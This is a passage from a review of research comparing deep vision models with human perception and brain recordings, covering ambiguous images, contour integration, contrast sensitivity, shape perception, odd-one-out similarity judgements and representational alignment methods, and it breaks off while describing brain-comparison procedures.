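The networks needed less rabbit in the mixture than people did to answer "rabbit". If lapses are ignored, these values imply that near the boundary, at α = 0.45, people would answer "rabbit" about a third of the time and ResNet-50 nearly three-quarters of the time. All eight networks leaned towards "rabbit" more than people did at every guidance scale. CORnet-S, whose design is inspired by the brain, was no closer to people than the others. When the team repeated the experiment with elephants and rabbits, people were again less biased than the networks, although AlexNet then leaned towards "elephant".

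The midpoint of 0.5 is halfway between two descriptions as CLIP encodes them, and the picture made from it may not be half duck, so people were not more correct for coming closer to 0.5. The meaningful result is the distance between the human and network curves. The finding that most networks had steeper curves is less secure. People used their own devices, including phones, and may have tired over 300 trials, both of which could flatten their curves. Many of the confidence intervals Hu and colleagues give for the slopes also exclude the slopes themselves.

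### Joining fragments into an outline

People can recognise a frying pan from a scatter of short lines along its edge. In this process, called contour integration, the visual system links separate pieces into a continuous outline, which helps when an object is partly hidden. People do it much better when the pieces line up.

Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested contour integration with pictures of 48 everyday objects in twelve categories. They replaced each outline with fragments and varied the number of fragments in nine steps, from 12% to 100% of the maximum that would fit without overlapping. One group of 25 people saw short line segments pointing along the outline, and another 25 saw round dots, which have no direction. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the viewer picked one of the twelve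 categories. Guessing would give 8% correct.

The team gave the same task to 1,038 models in up to two ways. Where a model already produced ImageNet labels, they converted these to the twelve categories. They also fitted a new readout for every model, using 120 other fragmented pictures at each level. The fitted lines for people and for the models that the team had not trained themselves give these accuracies:

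| Fragments shown | People | Models with a fitted readout | Models using their own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 35% | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

Each doubling in the number of fragments raised people's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but raised the models' by only 6 with a fitted readout and 3 without. The average model with a fitted readout was as good as people on the outlines with the fewest fragments, but fell behind because it gained so little from additional ones. People and most models recognised the unbroken outlines and full-colour photographs almost perfectly, so a test on those images alone would have missed the difference.

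Accuracy varied widely between models. It correlated at 0.81 with the number of training images, and only models trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. Computation per image mattered less, and network type had little effect. GPT-4o, which is several generations older than OpenAI's current models, came close to human accuracy without a fitted readout.

Comparing segments with dots tests whether direction helps. Lonnqvist and colleagues call the gain in accuracy from dots to segments the integration bias. People had a large bias, while models had a smaller one on average. The bias was larger in models trained on more data (a correlation of 0.59). Models with a larger bias were also more accurate overall, but part of that relationship is unavoidable, because a model that guesses on both kinds of picture must have a bias of zero.

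The team got more direct evidence about cause by training small ResNets on fragmented pictures as well as ordinary ones. These networks acquired an integration bias and relied on shape more than a network that other researchers had trained specifically to do so, though they became slightly worse at full-colour photographs. But training with dots alone also raised reliance on shape above that network's level. Training on sparse outlines of any kind may therefore be enough to produce this effect, whether or not the pieces have a direction.

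### Detecting, masking and matching contrast

Contrast is the difference between the light and dark parts of a pattern relative to its average brightness. Vision scientists have measured how people respond to it for decades, using patches of blurred stripes so simple that almost nothing else varies. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, compared 45 image encoders with these measurements on three kinds of task:

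- In contrast detection, the observer has to tell a faint pattern from a uniform grey field. The threshold is the lowest contrast at which this is possible.
- In contrast masking, the observer has to detect a pattern on top of another pattern, the mask. The threshold usually rises as the mask gets stronger.
- In contrast matching, the observer adjusts one clearly visible pattern until its contrast looks the same as that of another pattern with wider or narrower stripes.

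People detect stripes of medium width best, with two to four light-dark pairs per degree of visual angle. (A thumbnail at arm's length covers about two degrees.) The contrast sensitivity function, which the previous section described as a guide to blurring images, describes how well people detect stripes of each width. The curve flattens when patterns are clearly visible, so stripes of equal physical contrast look about equally strong whatever their width. This effect, called contrast constancy, keeps an object's appearance stable as a viewer walks towards it.

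| Task | People | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at different stripe widths | Best at medium widths | Also best at medium widths, but does not follow the human curve | No consistent pattern |
| Masking | Threshold is nearly flat for faint masks, then rises | Similar slope | Similar slope, especially with a mask of random noise |
| Matching | Nearly flat at high contrast | Roughly flat, weaker for wide stripes | Roughly flat, weaker for wide stripes |

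None of the encoders followed the human detection curve. Some versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP came close to human results on masking, and matched or beat ColorVideoVDP, a program built to imitate the early stages of human vision. Most of the other encoders bore little resemblance to people on any task. Scores varied widely even between versions of OpenCLIP, and had no apparent relation to a version's size or performance on harder visual tasks.

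Cai and colleagues suggest that encoders learn what their training images contain. Photographs often show patterns on top of other patterns, but rarely a barely visible pattern on a plain background. The optics of the eye and the spacing of its light-sensitive cells also limit what humans can detect, and encoders don't have these limits.

### Giving a model a threshold

As the difference between two images shrinks, a person eventually reports that they can't see it, but an encoder still produces slightly different numbers if the arithmetic is fine enough. The experimenter must therefore decide how large a change in the activations counts as seeing the difference. Cai and colleagues also had to alter the encoders to accept fractional pixel values, because one step of ordinary 8-bit brightness is often larger than the smallest difference people can see.

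Cai and colleagues measured the angle between the activations for the two images, treating each set as an arrow in activation space:

S = (1/π) × arccos( (T · R) / (|T| |R|) )

T and R are the activation vectors for the test and reference images, T · R is their dot product, and |T| and |R| are their lengths. S is 0 when T and R point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens.

If anything with S above a cut-off, such as 0.01, counts as visible, the choice of cut-off can determine the result. Suppose a model responds to contrast exactly as human vision does. With a low cut-off, its curve would peak at medium stripe widths, like human detection. With a high one, its curve would be nearly flat, like human matching. An experimenter who compared that flat curve with human detection would wrongly conclude that the model differed from human vision.

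Cai and colleagues tested detection and masking without a cut-off. They used patterns with contrasts between half and twice the human threshold, and checked whether S rose steadily with contrast and whether its values were similar across stripe widths at the same multiple of the threshold. A rank correlation summarises both requirements, with 1 as the best score. A high score shows that the model's responses run parallel to the human curve in that region, but not that the model has the same limit as people.

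The team tried several measures of difference and kept the angle because it agreed best with human data. Choosing the measure this way favours the models. The team also had to assume a viewing distance, because an encoder receives pixels rather than viewing a screen from a given distance. A different assumption would shift every model's curve sideways relative to the human one.

The other two experiments required similar decisions. Hu and colleagues needed duck-or-rabbit answers from networks that give probabilities for 1,000 labels. ImageNet has three labels for rabbits and hares but only two for ducks, so they averaged the probabilities for each animal. They then converted the averages to a probability of "rabbit" and drew a random answer with that probability for each picture. If they had added the probabilities, a picture with equal averages would have had a 60% chance of "rabbit" rather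 than 50%, and the networks would have looked more biased. Always choosing the more likely animal could have made the curves steeper. In the experiment with fragmented outlines, fitting a readout doubled the models' slope.

*A Turing Test for Artificial Nets devoted to model Human Vision* (Vila-Tomás, Li and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem in general terms. An experimenter has to decide which layer to read from, how to read it, and whether the added readout counts as part of the model. The group, led by Jesús Malo in Valencia, also proposes a checklist of ten well-established facts about early vision. For example, perceived brightness levels off as light increases, and a mask interferes more with seeing a target when their stripes run in similar directions.

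They tried the checklist on three networks inspired by biology. A model whose stages they had designed to follow the visual pathway did best. A network tuned to predict how different two images look to people came second, and a similar network trained to divide images into regions came last. The first model was guaranteed to succeed on some items because its designers had built those properties in. Its behaviour with masks and backgrounds is better evidence, because that depends on how the stages work together. The checklist is useful mainly because it gives a separate result for each property, so a good result on colour can't offset a failure on masking.

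### Geometric shapes

Experiments with geometric shapes test more abstract perception than experiments on contrast and contour, which belong to early vision. They also compare networks with a rival explanation, that people store a shape as a short mental program built from symbols, such as "repeat a line four times, turning by a right angle". On this account, a square seems simple because its program is short. In earlier tests, a symbolic model based on this idea predicted human responses better than networks did.

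In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison using newer networks. The first task used eleven four-sided figures, from a square to a completely irregular shape. People had picked out the odd figure in a group, and their speed and accuracy showed how different each pair of figures looked. The researchers correlated these differences with distances between the networks' activations. The correlation was about 0.9 for the best networks, compared with 0.68 for the symbolic model and a ceiling of 0.99. Adding the symbolic model to a leading network, DINOv3, did not improve the prediction.

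The symbolic model did better in the second task, though the networks still beat it. People memorised one of 68 shapes and then found it among six, and Pajot and colleagues predicted how long they took to choose. The best version of DINOv3 correlated with these times at 0.54. Adding the length of each shape's shortest program in the symbolic model raised the correlation to 0.71, against a ceiling of 0.90, so the programs evidently captured something about the shapes' complexity that the networks did not.

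In the third task, networks had to match photographs of 24 things, such as a giraffe or a key, to drawings made from a few lines, triangles, squares and ellipses. When the researchers ranked the possible matches by similarity, the correct one ranked 2.2 on average for the best network. They assumed a rank of 1 for people because the drawings are easy to recognise.

The amount of training data best predicted similarity to people in the first two tasks, as it did for fragmented outlines. In the third task, the training method seemed to matter more. Larger data sets tend to be more varied, so these comparisons can't show whether quantity or variety makes the difference. For each network, the researchers used the layer that best fitted the human data, which raises its score somewhat.

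### The dispute over what good predictions show

By the early 2020s many researchers called deep networks the best available models of human vision, mainly because the networks predicted human errors and brain activity better than anything else. Bowers and colleagues replied that such predictions can rest on shortcuts that people never use. In one experiment they describe, researchers added to each photograph a tiny patch of pixels whose position depended on the object's category. Networks learned to classify the photographs by the patch instead of the object. When the patches were suitably placed, such a network could resemble monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex as closely as one trained normally.

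Their second argument is a long list of psychological findings that networks failed to reproduce. One concerns the relations between an object's parts. People learned to recognise figures made of connected lines, then saw altered versions. They often accepted a version as the original figure when two lines had moved but every line was still above or below the same neighbours. They rarely did so when a single line had moved from above its neighbour to below it, even though fewer pixels had changed. Networks classified both versions as the original, even after training on such relations.

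People find it harder to judge whether two short vertical lines are out of alignment when a square surrounds them. Adding more squares on either side makes the task easier again, an effect called uncrowding. This apparently happens because people see the squares as a group separate from the lines. Standard networks do not show uncrowding.

Bowers and colleagues want models to face severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong in the relevant way. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) uses the example of the rearranged parts, where a network that has learned only the parts does well until the relations between them change. It also repeats the complaint that peer review rewards experiments designed to find similarities, which leaves researchers little incentive to run severe tests.

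Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) answered critics of networks in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*. They argue that a network's failure counts against the particular hypothesis that network expresses, whether about a design, a task or a set of training images. Researchers can then express a better hypothesis as another network. Networks also carry out visual tasks and make predictions for any image, so researchers can test the same model on both natural photographs and laboratory stimuli. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) similarly value networks as a general framework that can still incorporate individual psychological effects.

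In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) accept many of the failures, but treat them as describing the models of the time and as a list of what future models should explain. They are not surprised that networks trained to label still photographs fail at other tasks. They add that, for many of those tasks, no traditional model that works from images succeeds either. They think an explanation can't be trusted unless it can predict, and that prediction alone doesn't add understanding.

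In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues deny that they want to abandon networks. They object to requiring models to process photographs, because this excludes simpler models that already explain some of the findings. They also reject the idea that controlled experiments neglect prediction, since a model still has to predict the result, and its success then gives some evidence about why the result occurs. They concede that networks have had some successes. For example, networks trained without labels, unlike those trained with labels, reproduce certain human illusions of glossiness.

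The three experiments support Bowers and colleagues' case for varying one property at a time. Most models gained very little from extra fragments despite near-perfect accuracy on whole outlines, and OpenCLIP's detection was erratic despite its good masking curve. Both failures appeared only when experimenters varied one property and looked at the whole curve.

The evidence on networks' prospects as models of human vision is mixed. The fragment experiment supports Wichmann and colleagues, since the failure shrank with more training data and had almost disappeared in GPT-4o. In the work on geometric shapes, networks similarly overtook a symbolic model that had once outperformed them. In contrast detection, however, encoders that did better on harder tasks were not consistently more human-like. The duck-rabbit experiment provides little evidence about progress, since its eight classifiers were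 all trained on ImageNet and none was a recent large model.

Golan and colleagues are right that one network's failure does not refute all networks. By the same reasoning, if networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, a network that reproduces a curve measured in humans supports only the hypothesis it expresses, and researchers still have to work out what that hypothesis is.

### Why the same curve can come from different operations

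Neuroscientists have traditionally attributed contour integration to sideways connections in V1, which link neurons that respond to edges in line with one another. Most of the models that Lonnqvist and colleagues tested have no such connections, yet many did better with segments than with dots, as people do. They conclude that a network can learn contour integration without these connections if it is trained on enough images. If so, networks and people may join the pieces in different ways. A network might also do better with segments without joining them at all, because each segment shows the tilt of the outline at one spot and a dot does not.

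Masking is even more ambiguous, because the experimenter's measure can produce it. Suppose that a mask gives an activation arrow 10 units long, and a faint test pattern adds 1 unit at right angles. The arrow turns by 5.7 degrees. If a stronger mask makes the arrow 20 units long, the same test pattern turns it by only 2.9 degrees, and would have to be twice as strong to turn it by 5.7 again. The threshold therefore rises with the mask, even though the system only adds the two responses. If the plain background also contributes to the arrow, a faint mask hardly changes the arrow's length, so the threshold curve starts flat, as the human curve does.

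The angle cannot fully explain the results for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, because Cai and colleagues used it for all 45 encoders and most did not match people. But using it means that a human-like masking curve could arise in at least two ways. The encoder may weaken its response to a pattern when others surround it, as in divisive normalisation, a common explanation of masking in the brain. Or the encoder may simply add the patterns together, and the comparison of angles then produces the masking curve.

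## Representation: comparing a model's geometry with human similarity judgements

People's judgements of which pictures are alike give clues to their representational geometry, which is how they represent pictures in relation to one another. Researchers can calculate a model's geometry directly from its activations, but they can only infer a person's from their choices.

### The odd-one-out task

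In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. Someone who picks the truck from a dog, a cat and a truck has treated the dog and the cat as the most similar pair. The task avoids rating scales, which people use in different ways. For a model, the experimenter compares the activations for each pair of images, usually by the angle between them, and takes the image outside the closest pair as the odd one out. The model's score is the proportion of triplets on which this image matches a person's choice, and guessing would score one-third.

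Much of the evidence comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Martin Hebart and colleagues asked 12,340 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three of these objects, and gathered 4.7 million choices. The odd one out is obvious among a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not among a knife, a table and a candelabra. When many people judge the same triplet, one person's choice matches the most common choice among the others about 67% of the time, which is the ceiling for a model's accuracy at predicting the choices in THINGS.

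Researchers can turn choices into similarities by counting when the set of images is small. *From photos to sketches* defines the similarity of two objects as the share of their triplets in which people picked the third object. If a dog and a cat appear together in 40 triplets and people pick the third object in 36 of them, the similarity of dog and cat is 0.9. THINGS has too many objects for this method, because they form 1.7 million pairs and 4.7 million choices cover each pair only about eight times.

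Researchers therefore fit an embedding, which describes each object by a few dozen numbers, one for each dimension. A dimension might be how much an object has to do with food, or how round it is. The fitting procedure adjusts the numbers until they predict people's choices as well as possible. For three images a, b and c, the prediction is:

P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

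S_bc is the similarity of b and c, and T is a temperature that sets how random the choices are. If S_bc is 2, S_ac is 1, S_ab is 0 and T is 1, the predicted probabilities of choosing a, b and c are 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising T to 2 lowers the probability of choosing a to 51%.

The third image affects how similar the other two seem. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people judged chrome to be similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but not when it was tin. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued in 1977 that similarity can't be a distance, because people's judgements depend on context and one thing can seem more like another than the other way round. The distance between two points is the same in both directions. Robert Nosofsky replied in 1986 that a geometric account can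 still predict judgements well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context. The similarities from THINGS are averages over many third objects, so they leave out the effects of context.

The instructions people receive also affect their similarity judgements. *Dynamics of visual object coding within and across the hemispheres* asked one group to pick the image that looked different and another to pick the one that was conceptually different. The THINGS task let people follow their intuition, so their choices mix appearance with knowledge, such as what an object is for. A vision model's similarities may therefore differ from theirs for reasons that have little to do with sight.

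### Dissimilarity matrices and RSA

A dissimilarity matrix is a table that lists the same images, in the same order, down the side and along the top. Each cell gives the difference between two images within one system. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic version, in which the table is symmetric and its diagonal is zero because an image does not differ from itself. For a model, the difference is often one minus the correlation between the activations for the two images. For people, it can come from an embedding or from a multi-arrangement task, in which they arrange images on a screen so that similar ones are close together.

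Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the dissimilarity matrices of two systems, counting each pair of images once. Its main attraction, as *Representational geometry* explained in 2013, is that researchers do not have to match the units of one system with those of the other. This made it possible to compare monkey and human IT. Researchers often correlate the ranks of the dissimilarities, because distances between activations and distances inferred from choices are on different scales.

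Four images of a dog, a cat, a car and a truck form six pairs, ranked here from most similar (1) to least similar (6). Model B represents only whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle, so many of its pairs tie and share an average rank.

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog–cat | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Car–truck | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dog–car | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Dog–truck | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
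| Cat–car | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Cat–truck | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |

Model A's ranks differ from people's by 2, 1 and 1 on the first three pairs and match on the rest. The squared differences add up to 6. With n pairs and no ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83

The four images also form four triplets, and Model A's choice of odd one out matches people's on three of them. The exception is the triplet of dog, cat and car. People choose the car, but Model A's odd one out is the cat because its representation of the dog is closer to the car than to the cat. Few people would judge the dog to be more like the car, and neither the high correlation nor the score of three out of four shows what kind of mistake the model made.

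Model B's rank correlation with people is also 0.83, but it agrees with them on all four triplets, so the two measures can rank models differently. Each triplet contains two animals and a vehicle, or the reverse, so a model can match people's choices just by telling animals from vehicles. A model can therefore score well on a triplet test with mixed categories by getting only the broadest divisions right.

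### Training matters more than size

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used THINGS to find out what makes a network's geometry more human-like. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly predicted agreement with people (a correlation of 0.10). Networks of different designs that shared a training objective agreed with people about equally, even though their ImageNet accuracy varied considerably. Adding more units or layers did not consistently increase agreement.

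The training objective did matter, since copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives received quite different scores. Some self-supervised networks learn to give similar activations to altered versions of the same image and different activations to different images. These networks agreed with people more than networks that learned only to match the altered versions, although the latter were more accurate on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that the training objective and data mattered more than the network's design and size for two sets of judgements from the multi-arrangement task.

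These scores use each network's activations unchanged, so they may understate what a network has learned if its activations contain the relevant information but give it too little weight. Suppose a network represents each image with two numbers, one for colour and one for whether the object is alive. A brown dog is at (3, 1), a brown car at (3, 0) and a white cat at (1, 1). The dog is 1 unit from the car and 2 from the cat, so the cat is the odd one out. Multiplying the second number by three would put the dog 3 units from the car and still 2 from the cat, so the odd one out would be the car, which most people would choose.

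For this reason, researchers often fit a linear transformation before comparing a network with people. The transformation multiplies the network's activations by a matrix, W, which can strengthen, weaken and mix its features, much as Nosofsky proposed reweighting the dimensions of human similarity. They fit W to make people's choices as probable as possible, with a penalty to discourage extreme values. They then test the transformed network on objects left out of the fitting.

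After fitting, the networks trained on captions or on about three billion labelled photographs did best, agreeing with people on 60% to 61.5% of triplets. An embedding fitted directly to human choices reached about 64%. The caption-trained networks scored about the same, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more images alone would close the gap. They also found that networks captured some human dimensions, such as food and animals, much better than others, such as sports and royalty.

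### AligNet: teaching a human-like geometry

Another way to close the gap is to include human judgements in the training. THINGS has millions of choices, but they concern only 1,854 images, too few for retraining a large network. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, solved this problem by having one model imitate people and generate judgements about many more images. Their method, AligNet, has three steps:

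1. They made a teacher from SigLIP, an image-text model, by fitting a linear transformation to the human choices in THINGS. They fitted it to estimated probabilities for all three choices in each triplet, so that the teacher would also be uncertain where people were. Its agreement with people rose from 44.24% to 61.7%.
2. They used the teacher's activations to sort ImageNet's training photographs into 500 clusters. They then assembled ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three possible choices.
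3. They retrained existing networks, the students, to give probabilities close to the teacher's. A penalty kept each student's weights near their original values so that it would not lose what it had already learned.

The students included DINOv2, SigLIP and several vision transformers trained on ImageNet labels. To test them, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people at three levels of abstraction and called the data set Levels. Five people judged each triplet. The table gives the range of the students' scores. Human agreement is how often one person's choice matched the most common choice among the other four.

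| Images in the triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories (coarse) | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% | 61.92% |
| All from one category (fine) | 46.04–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% | 65.92% |
| Two from one category, one from another (boundary) | 70.37–93.67% | Up to 93.24% | 89.21% |

Retraining made the largest difference on the coarse triplets. Before it, one of the networks did barely better than guessing on them. Most of the networks already placed similar things near each other, but they represented the relations between broad groups poorly. One vision transformer put lizards near plants and fruit with a similar colour, texture or background. After retraining, it put lizards closer to other animals.

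The students score 65.70% or more on coarse triplets, above human agreement of 61.92%. A student's answer counts as correct if it matches the most common choice of five people. If three people pick the truck and two pick the dog, a model that picks the truck gets full credit, while two of the five people disagree with the majority. A model that has learned what people usually choose can therefore outscore a typical person without being more human-like.

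The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured people's uncertainty by how long they took to answer, and a model's by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the three choices. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the two was at most 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterwards. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now several generations old, scored about as well on Levels as the better networks did before retraining, and well below the students.

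Retraining also helped the networks classify images. When they saw only one labelled example of each class, accuracy improved for 32 of 40 combinations of network and data set. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

AligNet shows that the design of ordinary vision transformers does not prevent them from having a more human-like geometry. It does not show that networks would arrive at this geometry without human judgements, since the students learned it from a teacher fitted to people's choices. The evidence is weaker for fine relations than for broad ones, because on fine triplets no student reached the level of human agreement and the best score was no higher than before.

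### The dimensions behind a match

A model and a person can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. Both may separate an orange from two hammers, one because the orange is food and the other because it is round. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences between people and VGG-16, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels. They calculated the network's choices on 20 million triplets and fitted an embedding to them, as they did with the 4.7 million human choices.

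The analysis gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Two researchers looked at the highest-scoring images for each dimension, without knowing which system it came from, and judged whether the images shared a meaning, an appearance, or both. Most human dimensions were semantic, such as "animal" or "food". The network had far more visual dimensions, such as "round" or "green", and more that mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks, including CLIP, also had a visual bias, though CLIP's was smaller.

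RSA gave a correlation of 0.55 between the two geometries, which would normally count as moderate agreement. Individual dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even closely matched dimensions differed in some ways. On one dimension that seemed to represent animals in both systems, the network gave very low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. Standard methods for interpreting networks had not revealed this mismatch, which appeared only when Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions with human ones. The images they generated to maximise a dimension of the network, for example, fitted the label that people had given it.

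They then removed one dimension at a time from each embedding to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice using different dimensions, so agreement on the odd one out is weak evidence that two systems find the same properties important. However, the human dimensions also come from choices, so they describe what people use when they compare objects at leisure. People may rely more on appearance when they recognise something at a glance.

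A later study gives a more favourable picture of what networks have in common. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the geometry of each of 162 models into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Online volunteers then labelled a sample of the dimensions. They found no clear meaning in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. About 80% of the most shared dimensions were semantic or a mix of semantic and visual.

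The shared dimensions were also closer to human judgements. When Mahner and colleagues divided each model's dimensions into two halves, the more widely shared half predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices and the other half 37%. Chance is 33%, so neither half did well alone. Retraining with AligNet increased the proportion of shared dimensions in eight of nine models, which suggests that models become more similar to one another as they become more similar to people.

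The 2025 and 2026 findings are consistent because a dimension can be common to many models without having much influence in any of them. How widely models shared a dimension was almost uncorrelated with how much it contributed to a model's geometry (0.08). A network can therefore contain human-like semantic dimensions while its similarities depend heavily on visual features specific to that network.

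The 2026 team found no single factor in design, training data or objective that explained why some models had more shared dimensions than others. Some of their comparisons involved only nine or ten models, too few to rule out moderate effects. Among 25 copies of ResNet-50 trained on different visual tasks, the task did make a clear difference. Object and scene classification produced the most widely shared dimensions.

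### Training with eight labels instead of a thousand

AligNet used human choices to make broad relations more human-like. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) achieved something similar by training networks on much simpler labels. They wanted to know whether learning a thousand categories was necessary or even helpful.

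To make the labels, they took CLIP's activations for the ImageNet photographs and found the directions along which these varied most. They split the images at the midpoint of the first direction, which roughly separated natural things from manufactured ones. Splitting them again along the second direction gave four classes, a third split gave eight, and so on up to 64. They then trained new networks from scratch on the same photographs, changing only the labels, and used RSA to compare each network with the human embedding from THINGS, without fitting a linear transformation.

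Networks trained on eight classes matched human judgements better than otherwise identical networks trained on the usual 1,000. They also did better than every off-the-shelf model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, which were trained on far more images. The advantage held for 82% of the 1,854 kinds of object and appeared in four network architectures. With coarse labels, networks trained on 10,000 images matched human judgements better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

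CLIP had influenced the labels, so some of what CLIP had learned could have reached the new networks through them. But an eight-class label carries at most three bits of information about an image, and labels from AlexNet or from a self-supervised network worked too. Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these labels again beat the 1,000-class network, though not the networks trained on labels from CLIP. The choice of classes still mattered, since broad categories from WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, beat the 1,000-class network only when there were at least ten of them.

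Keeping only the few strongest directions in a 1,000-class network's activations did not make it as human-like as the coarse networks, so the coarse networks had not simply learned a reduced version of the normal geometry. Learning a few broad classes appears to organise the whole space around them, with animals, food and vehicles forming separate groups even though none of these was a training label.

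The result may depend partly on the test. Most pairs of objects in THINGS belong to different broad groups, so a network that separates the groups well will score highly, as Model B did in the worked example. A network can learn eight broad labels without learning how a spaniel differs from a terrier, and Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people must learn finer distinctions in some other way. A test on the fine triplets in Levels would show how much a network trained on coarse labels loses on these distinctions. The comparison with ready-made models also left out those retrained on human judgements, so it does not show whether coarse labels work better than AligNet.

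### Does the best-fitting model have the right geometry?

Mehta and Bonner compared geometries without fitting anything to human choices, whereas many other studies first fit a linear transformation to those choices. Fitting can reveal information that a network underuses, but it can also make different networks look alike. For a network with 768 units in the relevant layer, the transformation matrix W has 589,824 adjustable numbers. Testing on new objects guards against memorised choices, but the network that scores best after fitting may not have been the most human-like before fitting.

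In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested the procedure using model recovery, which means running it on data whose source is known. They fitted each of 20 networks to 4.5 million human choices from THINGS, then adjusted each network's temperature (the T in the choice rule) so that its choices varied as much as people's do.

Next, Avitan and Golan replaced the human participants' choices with synthetic choices generated by one of the networks. They fitted new transformations to the synthetic data for all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the choices, starting again from each network's original activations. If the procedure works, the network that generated the choices should predict further choices best. They repeated this with each network as the source, using 30 random samples of triplets for each, for a total of 600 tests for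 each amount of data.

| Synthetic choices available for fitting | How often the best-fitting network was the source |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | Below 20% |
| 100,000 | Below 50% |
| 4.2 million | Below 80% |

The procedure did better than guessing, which would be right 5% of the time. But with 100,000 choices, a typical size for a smaller experiment, the best-fitting network was usually the wrong one. Even with about as much data as THINGS contains, the procedure failed more than a fifth of the time.

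The errors were systematic. One version of CLIP often predicted choices better than the network that had generated them. Giving every network the same number of features did not reduce the errors, so the extra parameters fitted for networks with more units did not explain them. Avitan and Golan found that a network was harder to identify if fitting had changed its geometry a great deal or if its transformed activations varied along many dimensions. In both cases, other networks could predict its choices about as well as it could itself.

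The source was easier to identify with less flexible fitting, which means either using the original activations (the least flexible option) or giving each unit a single weight without mixing units. But these two methods predicted real human choices much less well than the full transformation. With the full transformation, several networks came close to the human ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher who considered only predictive accuracy would therefore choose the full transformation, even though it makes the networks hardest to tell apart.

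This trade-off affects some of the 2022 findings more than others. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that design and size mattered little both before and after fitting, so those findings do not depend on the transformation. But the advantage of training on captions or very large collections became consistent only after fitting. Avitan and Golan enlarged their set to 30 networks and checked only whether the best-fitting one had the same type of training as the source, which it did 73.7% of the time. A high fitted score is therefore uncertain evidence about which kind of training produces a human-like geometry. The problem matters less for AligNet, which fits a transformation to build a better teacher but tests the students without a transformation.

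The correct network was always among the 20 candidates in these simulations, but no candidate in a real experiment is a human visual system. Passing a recovery test is therefore only a minimum requirement for a method, and the best candidate may still be a poor model of human vision.

Choosing images on which the models disagree could make it easier to tell them apart. In the worked example, people, Model A and Model B all give the same answer on three of the four triplets, so only answers to the triplet of the dog, the cat and the car can separate the models, and thousands more answers to the other three would not help. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) applied this principle to judgements of how different faces look from one another. In simulations with three families of images, the model that generated the judgements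 was identified more often with sets chosen to make the models disagree than with random sets.

Avitan and Golan also suggest limiting the transformation, for instance by forbidding negative values so that features cannot cancel each other out. They caution that their recovery rates apply to this task and set of networks. Brain recordings provide many continuous measurements per image instead of a single choice and have their own kinds of noise, so the trade-off could be milder or more severe for brain data.

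## Representation: comparing a model's activity with brain recordings

Recordings from visual cortex are a more direct measure of the visual system's response to an image than people's choices are. But no neuron or voxel obviously corresponds to a particular unit in a model. Researchers therefore need a rule for matching the two, and much of the disagreement in this field is about which rule to use.

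### From recordings to a score

Most comparisons follow roughly the same procedure. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, applied it to more than 600 models and eight data sets. The data were recorded with electrodes in monkeys, and with fMRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp) and MEG (sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields) in people.

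1. Experimenters show images to people or monkeys, usually several times each, and average the responses. They run the same images through the model and save the activations of each layer.
2. They set some images aside for testing. Using only the rest, they find the layer that best predicts a given brain region.
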